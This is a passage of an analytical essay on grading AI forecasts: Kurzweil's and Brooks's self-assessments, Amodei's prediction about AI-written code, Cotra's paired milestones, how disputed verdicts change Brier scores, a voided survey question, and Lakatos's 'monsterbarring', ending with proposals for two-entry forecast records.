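Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it was likely to come true within the next year or two. He points out that he predicted by decades, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. He applies the same standard to his bet with Mitchell Kapor. If a computer passed their Turing test in 2033, he says, he would lose the money but still consider his vision essentially correct. This is a milder and more reasonable version of Herbert Simon's defence of his chess forecast, since something that arrives in 2011 fits a picture of 2009 better than one of 2019. But the "essentially correct" category explains little of the disagreement, because without those 12 predictions Kurzweil still has 78 percent, nearly twice the volunteers' figure.

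### Keyboards and a dozen computers

Much of the rest depends on what words mean. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and graded this correct. He says that every portable computer had a keyboard when he made the prediction, and that by the time he graded it most did not, counting music players, cameras, phones and tablets. This argument uses "portable computer" in two senses. The later group includes music players, but the earlier one leaves out Nintendo's Game Boy, which had no keyboard in 1989. If only laptops count, the prediction was wrong, because they all still had keyboards in 2009.

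Kurzweil has a better argument in the full passage, which describes devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions, and so covers more than laptops. The prediction probably came true on this broad reading, but the same reading makes it much less daring than it sounds.

He also predicted that people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked in a network he called a body LAN. He graded this essentially correct. His example is somebody at a desk with a phone, a camera and a music player or headset in their pockets, and a notebook computer and a printer in front of them. That is about half a dozen devices, but he notes that many of them contain more than one computer, and that processors with two, four or eight cores would soon take the total past twelve. Under this method, a person with only an eight-core laptop and a four-core phone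 would have a dozen computers.

One of Armstrong's readers objected that a multicore processor is still one computer. The same reader thought Kurzweil called things "typical" when they were merely unsurprising and "common" when they were merely on sale. Few readers in 1999 would have pictured a printer as part of a network around the body, so "false" seems the fairer grade for 2009.

The volunteers may have been too harsh elsewhere. Another reader suggested that the volunteers didn't know how far the newest technology had spread, while Kurzweil tended to think it had spread further than it had. Showing them Kurzweil's explanations and asking them to grade again would have helped separate ignorance of the facts from disagreement about words.

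Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He argued that getting even 30 percent of the predictions right is far better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions. That is probably true, but readers asked what percentage chance would get right, and nobody had a good answer. A forecaster can raise the percentage by adding safe predictions, such as the one about local roads.

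In 2020 Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* repeated the exercise with 105 statements from the same book. The results were considerably worse, with more than half strongly wrong. A reader who had skimmed the list noticed that Kurzweil's worst misses concerned hardware, such as carbon nanotube chips, whereas several of his forecasts about speech recognition and translation had recently come true. This was only an impression, but anyone using Kurzweil's record to judge his AI forecasts should want the software predictions graded separately.

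### Brooks and the driverless taxi

Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, is a pessimist in this report's sense. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every January until 2050. He has not changed their wording. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, finds that the predictions have held up pretty well, though he was "a little too optimistic".

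Rodney Brooks can be both right and too optimistic because many of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and such a forecast fails only if the event comes early. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots* reported that he had 14 accurate predictions in January 2023. Some were accurate because nothing had happened yet. A critic in the Hacker News discussion *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) complained that "no earlier than 2025" would still be right if flying cars became widespread in 2060. But the forecasts were meaningful in 2018. Brooks reproduces twenty predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives were making in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true.

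The hardest case is Brooks's forecast that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's taxi company, had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years earlier than he had predicted. Instead of conceding, he created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take longer but are not what everyone had been promised. His reason was that people help Waymo's cars, every mile or two according to reports he cited. He explained that these people give the car advice, such as to go around a truck that isn't going to move, but don't steer it.

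In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion opened by calvinfo, one critic called this "rules lawyering" and cited California figures of about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" for Waymo. Somebody who had worked with such systems replied that a disengagement means switching to full manual control, and that companies keep the frequency of remote advice secret. The critic conceded the point and added that a car needing help every 10 or 20 minutes would not count as self-driving.

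The two sides mostly disagreed about a number that Waymo doesn't publish. Brooks gained some evidence in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and Waymo's cars blocked junctions. Waymo explained that its cars sometimes request a confirmation check at dark signals, and that these requests had piled up.

Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, answers that in 2018 everyone was promising cars that would drive themselves, and that he wants credit when this hasn't happened the way they said. A sympathetic column in the Arizona Daily Star repeats his reply that it was the promoters who changed the meaning of "self-driving". He has a point, because part of the appeal of a driverless taxi was not having to pay people to look after it. But his 2018 wording doesn't mention remote help, and he hasn't said how often a car can use it and still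 count as driverless. A critic in the 2025 discussion suspected that even once in 1,000 miles would be too often for him.

Brooks has a stronger argument that he uses less. His original forecast required arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, and after two dozen rides in 2025 he complained that Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him at his house.

In July 2026 he relaxed the rule on remote help for a different forecast, which said that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo expected to be in about ten by the end of 2026 and would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50, so he marked his forecast correct 18 months early. The concession was fair, but it did not change his grade. If he had also relaxed the rule for the 2032 forecast, his only remaining objection would have been about drop-off points.

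### Strict and loose readings by the same judge

Brooks also predicted that nobody would demonstrate a robot that could get around just about any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. He reported in January 2026 that nobody had. He excluded small four-legged robots because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful. His critic pointed out that the forecast required neither safety nor usefulness. Excluding them for those reasons clearly tightened the criterion. Other readers defended him with a reason he hadn't given, that these robots charge through clutter instead of finding a way around it. That reason is much better because it comes from the forecast's own wording.

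Brooks graded another entry leniently. He had predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing. Language models are deep learning, as a critic in the 2025 discussion objected, so the prediction came true only on a generous reading of "beyond". Brooks was right that the key idea was already in print in 2017, and he admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models.

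These choices all favour Brooks, but he marked another of his predictions against himself. He had expected companies to deploy, by 2025, a conversational agent that kept long-term context and didn't fall into obvious patterns. He judged this too optimistic because he thinks language models still lack a proper memory of past events. A more generous judge might have given him at least partial credit, since ChatGPT could store facts about its users from 2024. Brooks consistently demands a lot of machines, which helps him when he predicted that something would not happen soon and hurts him when he predicted that it would.

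### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a much shorter-term forecast in March 2025. He expected that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported this as 90 percent of "all the code produced". Amodei had said only "the code", which could mean the world's code, the code companies pay for, or the code at companies like his own.

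The six months ended in September. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, how the forecast had turned out. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, though Claude had no obvious bias against Amodei. Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI forecasts every year, graded the forecast "False in the relevant sense" in *2025 in AI predictions* and rejected the number of lines as a measure. Lines are a poor measure of programming, but a percentage of code needs some unit, and most people who heard "90 percent of the code" would probably have thought of lines.

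In October Amodei claimed success. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes him as saying that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but "that is absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. His claim narrows the forecast to companies unusually keen on AI. He also made it seven months after the forecast, so even if he was right, he hadn't shown that he met the deadline.

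In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt charitably reads the forecast as applying to Anthropic alone, and concludes that even this narrower claim had probably not come true. He counts the code that people commit to the relevant repositories, the shared stores where a company keeps code it intends to use. This measure excludes much of what AI writes.

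Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines by hand in a week, and AI writes another 9,000. AI has written 90 percent of the code. But if 8,000 of the AI's lines were quick experiments that the team threw away, AI wrote only 1,000 of the 2,000 lines committed, or 50 percent. The team may also be no faster at its main work, because it still writes as much by hand as before. Greenblatt makes a similar point in a passage that a reader of Redwood Research quotes. He guesses that even at 90 percent, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. Amodei had spoken of teams being roughly ten times as productive.

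By January 2026, Fortune (2026) considered Amodei's forecast largely true of Anthropic, which had said that Claude wrote almost all of its new product, Claude Cowork. Fortune put AI's share of code at most other businesses at 20 to 40 percent. The article also gave the forecast's window as six to nine months, which moved the deadline from September to December. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei was right about the direction of programming. But the forecast was plainly false about all code by September 2025 and probably false about Anthropic's code by then, though it later became much more accurate about Anthropic.

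Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in a later interview that progress in AI had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". He was talking about the technology as a whole, for which that margin is reasonable, but it is too wide for grading a forecast with a window of three to six months.

### Rules that make generous grading harder

Some people who grade forecasts now decide in advance how they will interpret ambiguous claims. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Two years later a reader graded eight of its predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. Where a claim was ambiguous, the grader used the meaning a careful reader would have taken in 2024, rather than the one easiest to defend afterwards.

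The grader also refused to count two favourable-looking results as successes. AI companies' revenue was growing very fast but was still well short of the $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched. Models had reached the benchmark scores he expected, but people had not experienced the shocking leap he described.

The prediction graded wrong was that freely available models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026 the best open models were only three to six months behind. A commenter thought the grade too harsh, since the strongest models were still proprietary. The grader admitted that the margin wasn't huge, but had already published a rule that the verdict would be reopened if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Readers can therefore check whether the grader sticks to it. A prediction graded "on track" is still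 a forecast and shouldn't be counted as a success.

Ajeya Cotra used a different safeguard for her January 2026 forecasts. In each of five fields, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one at about 20 percent. She reviewed all ten forecasts in mid-August.

| Field | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | Play *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player with 50 hours' practice: not done |
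| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: not yet | Make a short film fit for a festival: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: disputed |

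With two tasks per field, a grader can't choose the difficulty after seeing the result. If Cotra had forecast only that AI would "organise events", an optimist could have pointed to a birthday party and a pessimist to a wedding. The method works only if the two tasks differ enough in difficulty, and she decided afterwards that her two video tasks were too similar.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. The table alone doesn't establish this. Her probabilities implied that about five milestones would be met by December, and by August between two and five had been met, depending on how the three doubtful cases are judged. She also warned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

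She had two AI models, Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol, do much of the grading, but she checked their answers. Fable first judged that AI had already made the four-minute film. When she asked the models for the best actual examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming, so she left the forecast open.

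## What the cases share, and how the criterion changes a forecaster's score

The table below compares the main cases. The stated criterion is the event that the forecast was about, whether or not the forecaster expected it to happen. The last column records only whether that criterion was met, by the deadline if there was one, and not what success would have shown about the machine.

| Case | Stated criterion | Who changed it, and how | Met as stated? |
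|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast, 1950 | Judges right at most 70 percent of the time after five minutes, by about 2000 | The University of Reading loosened the test in 2014 by calling this a pass | No, 14 years late |
| Simon's chess forecast, 1957 | A computer is world champion within ten years | Simon loosened it by dropping the deadline | No |
| Levy's bet, 1968 | A program beats Levy in a match within ten years | Nobody | No |
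| Winograd Schema Challenge, 2010 | A score close to people's on paired sentences | Nobody, though its makers changed their minds about what it showed | Yes, by 2019 |
| Brooks's taxi forecast, 2018 | Driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city before 2032 | Brooks tightened it by ruling out remote help | Disputed |
| Alexander's bet, 2022 | Three of five prompts drawn correctly by June 2025 | Alexander loosened it after three months, then withdrew his claim | Yes, by June 2025 |
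| Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, 2022 | Two of seven milestones before 2026 | Nobody, though Barnett conceded early | Yes, on an ordinary reading |
| GPT-4's bar exam, 2023 | A score in the top tenth of test takers | Nobody, but OpenAI didn't say which test takers | Only against February takers |
| Caplan's bet, 2023 | A's on five of six midterms by January 2029 | Nobody | Open |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | An AI wins gold by 2025 | Christiano and Yudkowsky loosened the Grand Challenge's rules before the result | Yes, but not by the Grand Challenge's own rules |
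| Amodei's forecast, 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of "the code" within six months | Amodei loosened it to certain companies and a later date | No |
| Erdős problems, 2025 | AI solves ten open problems | Weil loosened it to finding published solutions | No |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | AI matches human efficiency on unseen games | ARC Prize loosened its policy by publishing results from a second harness | Yes, with the adapted harness |
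| AGI, 2026 | AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Brockman loosened it to a personal judgement | No |

Loosening is much more common in these cases than tightening, which only Brooks did. This may be surprising, because people who complain about moved goalposts usually have sceptics in mind. But the cases aren't a random sample, and we can't tell whether someone changed a criterion they never stated. Yasser Seirawan, the grandmaster who called computers "really quite dumb" just after one had beaten Kasparov, isn't in the table because he hadn't said beforehand what such a win would prove.

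In most cases where the criteria stayed the same, an opponent had agreed to them. Levy and Caplan each bet against named people on definite terms. Simon, Amodei and Brooks made their forecasts without an opponent and later judged their own wording. Alexander had an opponent and still announced victory too early, but his readers could hold him to the terms, and he retracted the claim.

Most verdicts in the last column are fairly easy. The difficult ones depend on details that the wording left out, such as the choice of test takers, the harness, or how much remote help a driverless car may use.

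### Ten forecasts, four of them disputed

A few disputed verdicts can decide who looks like the better forecaster. Suppose an optimist gives each of ten milestones an 80 percent chance, and a pessimist gives each 30 percent. Four milestones clearly happen, two clearly don't, and people disagree about the other four.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. The optimist's penalty is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for each milestone that happens and 0.8² = 0.64 for each that doesn't. The pessimist's penalties are 0.49 and 0.09. If all four disputed milestones count as met, eight of the ten happened:

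Optimist: (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16

Pessimist: (8 × 0.49 + 2 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.41

| How the four disputed milestones count | Optimist | Pessimist | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four met | 0.16 | 0.41 | Optimist |
| Two met | 0.28 | 0.33 | Optimist |
| One met | 0.34 | 0.29 | Pessimist |
| None met | 0.40 | 0.25 | Pessimist |
| All four dropped | 0.24 | 0.36 | Optimist |

The forecasts are the same in every row. The ranking flips because each forecaster always gives the same probability, so the winner is whoever's number is closer to the share of milestones that happened. Halfway between 30 and 80 percent is 55 percent. If *s* is the share that happened, the gap between the scores is

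pessimist's score − optimist's score = *s* − 0.55

If one disputed milestone is counted as met, *s* is 0.5 and the pessimist ranks higher, but if two are, *s* rises to 0.6 and the optimist ranks higher. A single verdict can therefore reverse the ranking of two people who disagreed strongly about all ten milestones.

Dropping the disputed forecasts seems fair to both sides, but it favours the optimist, because it leaves four successes out of six, or 67 percent, which is above 55. In effect, it assumes that the disputed milestones happened as often as the clear ones, and there is usually no reason to think so. In a clear success, the machine often did so well that the wording of the criterion hardly mattered, whereas disputed cases tend to be close to the threshold. If only one of the four disputed milestones really met its stated criterion, the true count is five out of ten, and the pessimist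 had the better record even though dropping the disputed cases makes the optimist look better.

If ambiguous cases are dropped, either forecaster could also look excellent just by disputing every loss. If the optimist can get the two clear failures declared ambiguous, only the four successes remain, and the optimist's score improves from 0.24 to 0.04. The pessimist can do the same with the four clear successes and finish with 0.09.

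It would be more honest to publish the range. The optimist's score lies between 0.16 and 0.40 and the pessimist's between 0.25 and 0.41, and on that evidence nobody can say who did better. The range also shows something that the ranking hides. A person who said 50 percent every time would score exactly 0.25 however the disputes came out, and the pessimist never beats that. (Scores from different sources aren't always comparable. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 0.53 as the score for even odds on one set of questions, because that project added up the errors for every possible answer.)

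### The persuasion question

The organisers of a 2025 AI forecasting survey had to make this kind of decision about real forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the survey's questions, which 421 people answered around the end of 2024. At the time, OpenAI rated its models on four kinds of risk, from low to critical. One question was whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a model that scored high or above on persuasion before any safety measures. The median forecast was 40 percent.

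In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rating system with one that left out persuasion. The company said it would handle that risk in other ways, such as by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. The organisers therefore voided the question.

Read literally, though, the question's answer was no, because it asked whether OpenAI would report a high score and OpenAI didn't. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a market that was also resolved literally. People had bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, and the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm it, so the market resolved to no.

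Voiding the persuasion question was better than resolving it as "no", which would have rewarded people who doubted that AI would become very persuasive, when a company had only changed its rating system. Metaculus labels such questions "annulled", meaning that the facts are clear but a key assumption behind the question has failed. It labels a question "ambiguous" if the facts are unclear. It scores neither kind.

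Even so, the possibility of voiding can distort a forecast, because forecasters have to think about which outcomes will survive to be scored. Imagine someone who believes there is a 40 percent chance that a model will reach the high level, but expects the company to abolish the category in half of those cases and never otherwise. The question then has a 20 percent chance of resolving to yes, a 60 percent chance of resolving to no and a 20 percent chance of disappearing. Among the outcomes that count, the chance of a yes is

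20 / (20 + 60) = 25 percent

A forecast of 25 percent now earns the best expected score, although the forecaster still believes the probability is 40 percent. There is no sign that OpenAI dropped the category to avoid reporting a high score. But a company that both measures the results and decides what to publish could do so, and forecasters have to allow for that.

The same change affected a question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, to which the median forecaster gave 30 percent. OpenAI's new category covered only biological and chemical risks. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues wrote that this question would have to resolve as ambiguous too, but the organisers eventually counted it as a yes. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old threshold, which a model could reach by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

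The decision was reasonable, because help with a biological weapon alone would have met the old threshold. But it affected the scores a lot. The other two risk questions resolved to yes, with median forecasts of 60 and 65 percent. Someone who gave the median forecast each time would have scored 0.26 on the three questions that counted. If the organisers had kept to what they wrote in May, the same person would have scored 0.14.

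Several of the survey's other questions changed in smaller ways.

| What the question asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score on the original seven tasks of RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research | The result that the organisers used covered five of the seven |
| Best score on the original 40 tasks of Cybench, a test of hacking skills | The best result covered 39 of them |
| Best score on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use | An update in July changed most of the tasks |
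| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | xAI acquired the social network X, so the organisers planned to estimate its revenue from AI alone |

Nobody made these changes to win an argument. The organisers had tried to prevent one of them by tying the Cybench question to the 40 tasks published in August 2024, but Planned Obsolescence notes that Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of those tasks for its own test. Criteria often shift by accident rather than through bad faith, even in a carefully written survey with a deadline only a year away.

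### Redefinition in mathematics

Mathematicians, too, have redefined words to get rid of awkward results. Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, tells the history of one such dispute as a conversation in a classroom. The pupils are discussing a formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

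V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One pupil imagines a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of the middle. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the same calculation gives 4. A pupil called Delta replies that this isn't a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single surface and the hollow cube has two. Someone then joins two pyramids along an edge, which gives 3, and Delta adds a rule about how many faces may meet at an edge. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and Delta adds another rule. Each time, Delta claims to be explaining what "polyhedron" had always meant.

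Lakatos calls this "monsterbarring". The teacher in his dialogue objects that it can dispose of any counterexample, with a redefinition that may be clever but is always made up for the occasion. Another pupil sarcastically suggests ending the argument for ever by defining a polyhedron as anything that fits the formula. Lakatos notes in a footnote that in 1852 the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli actually did refuse to call a certain star-shaped solid a genuine polyhedron because it didn't fit the formula. Larry Tesler described a definition of intelligence that works the same way, as whatever machines haven't done yet. Under that definition "machines are not intelligent" is always true, so it is no longer worth saying.

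The teacher also has to repair a mistake in his own proof. He tells the class that "intellectual honesty prevents me from making surreptitious changes", so he admits that the old version was wrong and replaces it, rather than saying that he had meant something narrower all along.

Redefining a term is sometimes reasonable. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the formula picked out a class of polyhedra that deserved its own name, those that can be stretched and bent into a sphere. Delta's instinct that the picture frame was a different kind of thing was therefore a good one. But the original claim was about all polyhedra, so it was still false.

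Lakatos's later test for science, the one behind the comparison with Neptune, also leaves room for revision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he let scientists keep a central idea after a failed prediction, as long as the changes they made around it led to new predictions and some of those came true. On this view, a sceptic may still believe that machines lack understanding after one failed forecast, or even several. The belief becomes hard to defend if every failure leads to a new excuse instead of a new prediction. The same goes for an optimist who redefines AGI after each missed date.

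### How experts defend failed forecasts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades. He asked some of them beforehand how much each possible outcome should change their confidence in the views behind their forecasts, then questioned them again once the outcome was known. Those who had been wrong changed their minds much less than they had said they should. Nobody has yet run this kind of experiment on AI milestones.

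The experts used a few defences. Some said that the event had almost happened, or that it would still happen and they were wrong only about the timing. Others blamed a shock that nobody could have foreseen, or said that theirs was the right mistake to make because the opposite error would have been worse. Experts whose forecasts had failed used these arguments much more than experts whose forecasts had come true. Simon's claim that thirty years instead of ten was a small error is a defence about timing, and so is Kurzweil's "essentially correct".

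Tetlock didn't think such defences were always wrong. Sometimes an event really does almost happen. But the person offering the defence has a motive for finding it convincing, so other people need a way to check it without guessing at motives.

### Four questions about a revision

Four questions do most of this work:

1. Did anyone make the objection before the result?
2. Does it apply equally to people?
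3. Does the person admit having lost on the stated criterion?
4. Does the new criterion have a threshold and a date?

An objection raised before a result can't be an excuse made up to dismiss it. One raised afterward may still be right, as the disappointment over chess showed, but it needs evidence that wasn't available earlier.

The second question identifies objections that would also disqualify people. If a machine isn't intelligent because it can't write a great novel, then hardly anyone is intelligent. But a test can work on people and fail on machines, as Chollet argued, so a critic may treat the two differently after showing that they get their results in different ways. The matching question for someone who loosens a criterion is whether they would be equally generous to the other side. Kurzweil allows himself a year or two for things that arrived late, so he should allow the same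 to a sceptic who predicted 2011 for something that arrived in 2009.

The third question is about the record, and the others are about the argument that follows. Admitting a loss hurts only one's pride, and it lets everyone discuss the machine's abilities without also settling who won. The fourth comes from Lakatos's demand for new predictions. A critic who says what a machine would have to do next, how well and by when, has made a new prediction that could also turn out to be wrong.

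The makers of the Winograd Schema Challenge do fairly well on these questions. They hadn't objected to their own test beforehand, but they credited the people who had. Their objection doesn't apply equally to people, but they had evidence for the difference because the models had trouble with explanations. They also admitted that their test had been defeated. They fail on the last question because the tasks they proposed next had no pass mark or date.

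Brooks does much worse with his forecast about driverless taxis. He brought up the cars' use of remote help only when Waymo's service already looked like the one he had said would take until 2032. Human drivers don't work entirely without help either, and a taxi driver who radios the office about a blocked road is still driving the taxi. Brooks hasn't conceded. He has kept the forecast's date, but he hasn't said how often a car may ask for help and still count as driverless.

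Brooks's objection about pick-up and drop-off points may still justify scoring the forecast as correct. The four questions can show that an argument is bad, but the person making it sometimes has a good one too. Brooks could also fix the bad argument in a sentence, for example by saying that a car is driverless if it asks for advice less than once in 1,000 miles.

### Two entries for each forecast

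Many of these disputes continue because people want a single verdict on both whether the criterion was met and whether meeting it showed what the forecaster expected. A record of AI forecasts should therefore have two entries for each milestone. The first should give the criterion, the deadline, and the person who will decide, with the verdict added later. Its wording should not change once forecasts are in. In the second, written at the same time as the first, the forecaster should say what they expect success to show.

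| Forecast or test | First entry: the criterion | Second entry: what success was expected to show |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter on chess, 1979 | A program can beat anyone: met in 1997 | General intelligence: not shown |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | A score close to people's: met by 2019 | Common sense: not shown |
| Christiano on the olympiad, 2022 | Gold by 2025: met | A rise from 25 to perhaps 40 percent in the chance of AI that transforms the world by 2040: open |

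With these two entries, Hofstadter's change of mind doesn't look like an evasion. They record that a machine reached the milestone and that he was wrong about what this would mean, and both can be true.

Part of the second entry can be forecast and scored separately. Metaculus lets people link two yes-or-no questions and forecast the second on the assumption that the first resolves a particular way. Before July 2025, for instance, someone could have asked whether AI would settle a research problem at least 50 years old within a year of winning gold at the olympiad. The answer would have been yes, since AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős's in May 2026. A forecaster who expected the medal but thought it would lead to nothing in research would have scored well on the first question and badly on the second.

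The most obvious drawback of this practice is the extra work. Gil warns that several similar questions can confuse forecasters and divide their attention, although a second question on nearly the same subject may take little extra effort to answer. Linked questions also waste some forecasts. If AI had missed the gold medal, Metaculus would have annulled the question about what would follow a win, and nobody would have learned whether those forecasts were any good.

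The second entry is also harder to judge, because few people can say exactly what would show common sense, which is why they wanted a test. In her 2026 forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra said that where a task was too hard to test directly, she would rely on the judgement of friends who understand current AI well. That is sensible, but a reader who asked different friends might get a different answer. Even a neutral judge can be unsure. Gil describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. The two sides needed an arbiter to decide what "regularly" and "restaurant" meant, and the arbiter was still unsure of the verdict after giving it.

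A forecaster who has lost on the criterion could also point to a vague second entry and say that the important part of the forecast is still open. To prevent this, whoever keeps the record should score the first entry separately and publish that score even when everyone agrees that the test was poor.

Finally, a rule against editing the criterion can keep a bad test in use. An Atari game, for example, may be delaying the resolution of a question about general AI. Gil suggests that the organisers stop taking forecasts on the old question, score it by its original rules when the time comes, and open a better one beside it. People who relied on the old wording would still get the score they earned, but they may have to wait years for it if nobody runs the old test.
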